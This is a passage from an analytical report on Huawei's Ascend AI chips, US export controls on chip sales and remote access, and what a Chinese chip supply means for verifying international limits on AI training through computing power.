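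It is harder to say whether a foreign customer breaks US rules by renting an Ascend than by buying one. A renter never owns, stores or transports the chip, but it does run programs on it, which most people would call using it. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export regulations. But those opinions concerned the provider, and GP10 forbids use by anyone. Given what BIS officials told industry groups, a renter with business in the United States would be taking a real risk. A foreign company that bought Ascends for its own data centre would be taking a larger risk, as would a bank that financed the purchase.

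Huawei's partners can also serve foreign users without sending any chips abroad. In mid-November, a cluster of 950DTs began operating in Shantou, a port in southern China, next to a landing station for undersea cables. Foreign users send their data to Shantou for processing and get back only the results. This is called "token export", after the units of text that language models produce. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), which relays a report in the South China Morning Post, puts the Shantou cluster's cost at 1 billion yuan, or about $150 million. It also describes a 950DT cluster that opened in Shanghai in September, with room for up to 1,024 chips, so at least some 950DTs were in service before the volume supply that Xu expected around the turn of the year.

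A shortage of chips probably limits the overseas service more than US law does at present. ServerNews cites a Bloomberg report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia. That would be half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The service will therefore probably start small.

### What China may buy

US policy on sales of Nvidia chips to China has changed several times since early 2025. That April, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20, a chip the company had slowed down to comply with earlier limits. In July the government promised to grant the licences. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the much faster H200, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government, and in January 2026 BIS changed its licensing policy to match. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin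 chips remained off limits.

Officials defended the July reversal partly by pointing to Chinese competition. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued that H20 sales would deprive Huawei of a huge home market that it could use to grow and compete globally. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that China was capable of building its own chips and that the United States should stay a step ahead so that Chinese developers kept buying American ones. This is essentially Huang's argument, with a limit on how good the chips may be. The H200 is better than that standard requires, since it has about twice the computing power of Huawei's 950.

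Few of these chips have reached Chinese buyers legally. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 in 2025 and has since held back the H200. Chinese permission now matters more than US permission for the H200, but US law is still the obstacle for any better chip.

### What China may rent

Chinese companies could also use the best chips by renting them in a third country. Because BIS did not regard cloud computing as an export, a Chinese developer that could not import an Nvidia chip could lawfully run its models on the same chip in Malaysia, for example. Stan (2026), in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*, cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from chips rented abroad.

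The November rule, which took effect on the 19th, closes much of this gap. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the rule was meant to align the treatment of remote access with existing controls on physical shipments. It also said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which is an unusual announcement from the agency in charge of export controls.

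The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricts remote access to GPUs by regulating the chips rather than the rental contract. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier anywhere in the world now needs a licence to ship or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, including those companies' foreign subsidiaries. A data centre that begins serving Chinese customers after its chips arrive can also fall under the rule.

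An H100 scores about 15,800 TPP, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. That is a useful amount of computing power, but far less than the clusters of 100,000 chips or more on which leading developers train models. Huawei's 1,024-chip rental cluster, at 8.2 million TPP, falls below the threshold. The limit applies to each data centre, or to a group of data centres that share work as a unified whole, so a Chinese company might still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators. That would be enough for many everyday uses but would be a poor way to train a very large model.

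Wider exceptions also let Chinese companies keep using foreign data centres for the recommendation systems behind online shops and social media, and Stan reports that they can still rent capacity in the United States itself.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion to China. US-based companies are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) adds that Washington may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, further licence rules or additions to the Entity List. US officials suspect one Singapore company, Megaspeed, of passing on Nvidia chips.

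Two less prominent parts of the rule affect Huawei directly. BIS tightened the checks that foundries and packaging firms must make before they handle advanced chips for certain designers, which should make it harder to repeat the purchase of TSMC wafers that supplied the 910C. BIS also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that it had never enforced. But according to Morrison Foerster, it kept the worldwide scope of its rule on foreign-made advanced chips. The GP10 guidance relies on that provision. If Ascends are subject to US rules, as BIS maintains, Huawei would seem to need a US licence to send them to Malaysia or Brazil too.

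### Licensing and purchases in December 2026

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The public can comment until 19 January, so the details may still change. Morrison Foerster call some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, which matters to operators who believed they were following the law.

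Nvidia had begun to restrict such customers before the rule came out. It reportedly told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). A large provider could meet that condition and still exceed the government's threshold, which is based on computing power. After the rule came out, Nvidia warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits, according to *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026).

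More restrictions could follow. On 29 November Kevin Hassett, director of Trump's National Economic Council, said that controls would be "tightened up" if officials confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says* (2026), he also promised more rigorous procedures for sales of the next generation of chips. China's foreign ministry has accused Washington of abusing export controls and vowed to take "necessary measures".

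Martin Lau, the president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, expects the remote-access rule to hurt China's AI industry in the short term and to speed up the development of Chinese alternatives. Both effects are plausible, but the harm will come first, because companies that lose rented Nvidia chips in February will need replacements immediately and Huawei already has more orders than it can fill.

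## What would a Chinese chip supply mean for governing AI through computing power?

Export controls use computing power to hold back a rival, but governments could also use it to see who is training powerful AI models and to slow or stop training they consider dangerous. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that computing power suits this purpose better than data or algorithms, which are easy to copy. Large AI sites are hard to hide, whoever has a chip can keep others from using it, regulators can count chips and operations, and a few firms dominate the supply chain. At the time, TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. Ascend weakens some of these properties much more than others.

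### Finding large sites

Large sites that use Ascend chips are probably easier to find, because weaker chips take up more room for the same computing power. By Xu's figures, the full SuperCluster would need more than 10,000 cabinets and cover about nine football pitches.

Cooling equipment is the most useful sign of a data centre in satellite images. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) says satellites can reliably detect sites down to about 10 MW, the power that 10,000 H100s need. A site of that size has cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a fairly small building. At 1 MW the equipment resembles a hotel's or a supermarket's, and at 100 kW the whole data centre fits in a shipping container. The paper cites a test in which an image classifier found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below it.

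If a 950DT needs about as much power as an H100, which is only a guess, a 10 MW site would hold some 10,000 Ascends with the combined computing power of 5,000 H100s. Satellites could then spot a Huawei site at half the computing power of an H100 site. This advantage for detection will shrink as Ascends improve. It also assumes nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, and a photograph of a data centre doesn't show what its chips are doing.

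### Refusing supply

When a developer relies on Chinese chips, Beijing and Huawei can cut off its supply, but Washington can't. American leverage then comes from the chipmaking machines, memory and packaging tools that Huawei's suppliers need. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) recommends using this leverage to keep chip production concentrated, and allowing chipmaking equipment to go only to countries likely to accept international verification. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030, so this leverage should last for some years.

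Restricting sales of chipmaking machines is much blunter, though, than refusing a chip sale, which can stop one buyer this month. It lowers a whole country's output some years later, and affects a hospital's AI system as much as a reckless training run. The remote-access rule and the guidance on Ascends apply to some customers abroad, but neither lets American officials switch off a Huawei cluster in China.

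### Counting operations

Legal thresholds for AI training usually count arithmetic operations, so a training run counts the same on Ascend chips as on any others. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's frontier AI law of 2025 sets its threshold at 10^26. A developer can estimate the total by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by roughly six. For example, training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 operations.

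An outsider has to estimate from the hardware instead. One full-size SuperPoD has 8,192 chips at 1 PFLOPS each in FP8, or 8.2 × 10^18 operations per second. If 40% of this goes to useful work, the machine performs 3.3 × 10^18 useful operations per second and takes about 353 days to perform 10^26. The table applies the same 40% to other Huawei machines and assumes that the 256,000-chip cluster now in testing uses 950-series chips.

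| Machine | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperPoD, 1,024 chips | 28 days | 283 days | 7.7 years |
| SuperPoD, 8,192 chips | 3.5 days | 35 days | 353 days |
| Cluster, 256,000 chips | 3 hours | 1.1 days | 11 days |
| SuperCluster, 524,288 chips | 1.3 hours | 13 hours | 5.5 days |

Four full-size SuperPoDs working together would need about three months to reach a threshold of 10^26 operations, a plausible length for a training run. A monitor would therefore look for sites with several SuperPoDs and for the links between them. These sites would be large enough to be visible in satellite images.

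Some proposed treaties set the limit far lower. The strictest of those that Koopmanschap and Barten compare bans training above 10^24 operations. A 1,024-chip SuperPoD, the size Huawei now rents out abroad, could reach that limit in four weeks. It has the computing power of only about 520 H100s, well below what satellites can reliably detect, so a monitor would need records of where the chips went.

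The 40% efficiency figure is also a weak point. Outsiders know little about how efficiently Ascends run, and an operator could declare 20%, achieve 40% and use the difference for a second, secret training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists estimating a cluster's best achievable efficiency among the unsolved problems of verification. That estimate is probably harder to make for Ascends than for Nvidia chips, which far more people outside China have used.

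### A second supply chain

Koopmanschap and Barten think that governments could track new AI chips today, because TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the HBM, and only ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet machines. Huawei's supply chain increasingly bypasses these firms, but it also depends on a few companies. SMIC makes most of the processors, and CXMT makes most of the Chinese HBM. According to Epoch AI, rival designers such as Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba compete with Huawei for Chinese HBM, so CXMT's records would help set an upper bound on how many chips they could all be making with it. HBM records would miss the 950PR, which probably doesn't use HBM.

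A second supply chain therefore adds only a few factories to the list, but they are in China. Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme would halt production at any factory that inspectors can't track, and only the Chinese government could stop production at SMIC. Their proposal doesn't cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that denying China chips would strengthen its incentive to build a separate supply chain, which would reduce the ability to govern AI through computing power.

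Huawei's small share of world output is less reassuring for oversight than for the question of who is ahead, because oversight depends more on the absolute number of chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 320,000 950DTs in 2026. If linked together at 40% efficiency, they could perform 10^26 operations in nine days.

### Checking chips that one side makes for itself

Researchers worked out the basic verification methods before Huawei published its roadmap. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed tracking chips from the factory onward and rerunning parts of a declared training run to check whether the results match. In 2024 Akash Wasil and colleagues proposed a broader set of methods, including factory inspections, surprise visits to data centres and protection for whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues divided the problem into four things an inspector must establish: that declared work took place as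 described, that it followed the rules, that declared data centres did no other significant work, and that no undeclared data centres exist.

The last of these begins with each side declaring its chips and where they are, and inspectors would compare the list with factory records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes using documents to track components through the supply chain and placing inspectors and cameras inside the factories. For Ascends, this would require Beijing to open SMIC, CXMT and the packaging plants to inspection.

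Chips made before an agreement are harder to account for, and China already has several hundred thousand 910Cs. A developer could spread a training run across many small sites to avoid detection. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that training this way is less efficient and so takes more chips, which makes it hard to evade a registry that covers most chips. But newer methods can combine different kinds of chip, so a developer could add old, unregistered chips to a declared cluster.

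Inspectors can also be fooled. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a 2026 indictment in which US prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro shipped servers to China, then filled a site with dummy servers bearing copied serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment works. They also note that nuclear inspectors who concentrated on declared facilities missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

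An inspector could learn what known chips are doing from security features inside the chips or instruments attached to them. An H100 already has counters that record its operations, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses adapting them for oversight. Another feature, Confidential Computing, can let two parties run an agreed test on secret data without revealing the data to each other. Baker and colleagues name Huawei among the companies that have built or announced a version, but they expect existing versions to be hackable. American and Chinese inspectors would also have to trust chips designed by Huawei and Nvidia, respectively.

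External instruments look more promising between rivals, because both sides can examine them and fit them to existing chips. Power meters could reveal a cluster working harder than its declared task requires. Network taps could record samples of the data passing between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway that turns each packet of data into a hash, a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the contents. Passive optical splitters let the parties observe the components they don't trust, so they don't need a processor that both sides trust.

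Huawei's design may suit such taps fairly well. Optical cables link the cabinets, and Xu announced in 2025 that Huawei was publishing the specifications of UnifiedBus 2.0. But a tap between cabinets would miss traffic among the 64 chips inside each one, which together have the computing power of about 32 H100s. That gap hardly matters for a threshold of 10^26, but it could matter for the strictest treaty proposals.

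Rerunning a sample of the work is harder because the inspector would need Ascends, which might contain hidden functions, or would have to convert Huawei's code to run on other chips. Baker and colleagues report one expert's view that emulating an AI chip in software costs about 10,000 times as much as using the real one. If no method gives enough assurance, the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require the owner to turn the chips off, with inspectors or other approved checks confirming that they stay off. This works on any manufacturer's chips, but they can't do useful work while they are off.

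| Check | Whose cooperation it needs for Nvidia chips outside China | Whose cooperation it needs for Ascends in China |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and intelligence work | Nobody's | Nobody's |
| Declared inventories | Owners and host governments | Beijing's |
| Factory records and inspections | TSMC, the HBM makers and their governments | Beijing's, for access to SMIC and CXMT |
| Site visits, network taps and power meters | Operators and host governments | Beijing's |
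| Location checks and records inside the chip | Nvidia's, which Washington can compel | Huawei's and Beijing's |

### Location checks

The check on AI chips that Washington is closest to requiring would not affect Huawei's Ascend chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make exporters of advanced AI chips verify where the chips are. Exporters could do this through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026.

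The signal method uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. A reply that arrives within two milliseconds can't have come from more than 300 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the chip's software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The method can't find a chip stored in a warehouse, and a smuggler who took over one of the servers could fake the result.

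The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do it. Nvidia is already developing an optional version. In November 2026 the bill was one of three on chip security that the Senate might add to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three export-control bills. The main one would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

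China distrusts the idea of chips that verify their location. In July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20 and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A chip that only answers a timing signal can't be shut down through that signal, but some proposals go further. Barnett wants new chips to work only if they prove their location, which would let whoever controls the check disable them. Chinese buyers have good reason to worry about that, and they can avoid the problem by choosing Ascend chips.

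The same mechanism could work on Ascend chips if Huawei added it, but American officials would probably not trust servers and keys that Huawei controlled. To reach an agreement, the two governments would have to run the system jointly or choose measures outside the chip instead.

### Time and leverage

People who want international limits on AI disagree about whether export controls help achieve them. Barnett thinks they do, because they leave fewer chip factories and smuggled chips for a future agreement to track. Avellar and Grunewald add that enforcing the controls is a chance to test methods that an agreement would later need. Others argue that denying China chips speeds up the separate supply chain that Sastry and colleagues warned of, and treats the Chinese government as an adversary when inspections would require its consent.

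Baker and colleagues suggest that reliable checks on how customers use chips could replace some blanket bans. American companies would sell more, and Washington would learn more about what Chinese developers do. Beijing would have been easier to persuade before it began holding back Nvidia's H200 itself. The arrangement would also leave Ascend chips unchecked unless China accepted the same inspections for them.

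Controls on machines and memory seem to be buying time, since they limit how many chips an agreement would have to cover. But this benefit shrinks quickly. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of AI ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest of those rates, training that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.2 × 10^24 in four years. One of Huawei's 1,024-chip SuperPoDs could do that in five weeks, and satellites would not reliably find it.

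Hostility over chips need not rule out an agreement. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Neither country depended on the other for its warheads. Barnett proposes that, as a first step, the United States and China tell each other where their major AI data centres are. China could refuse more easily if it made its own chips than if it had to buy them. It would also have more that the United States wants to inspect, and could ask for access to American data centres in return.
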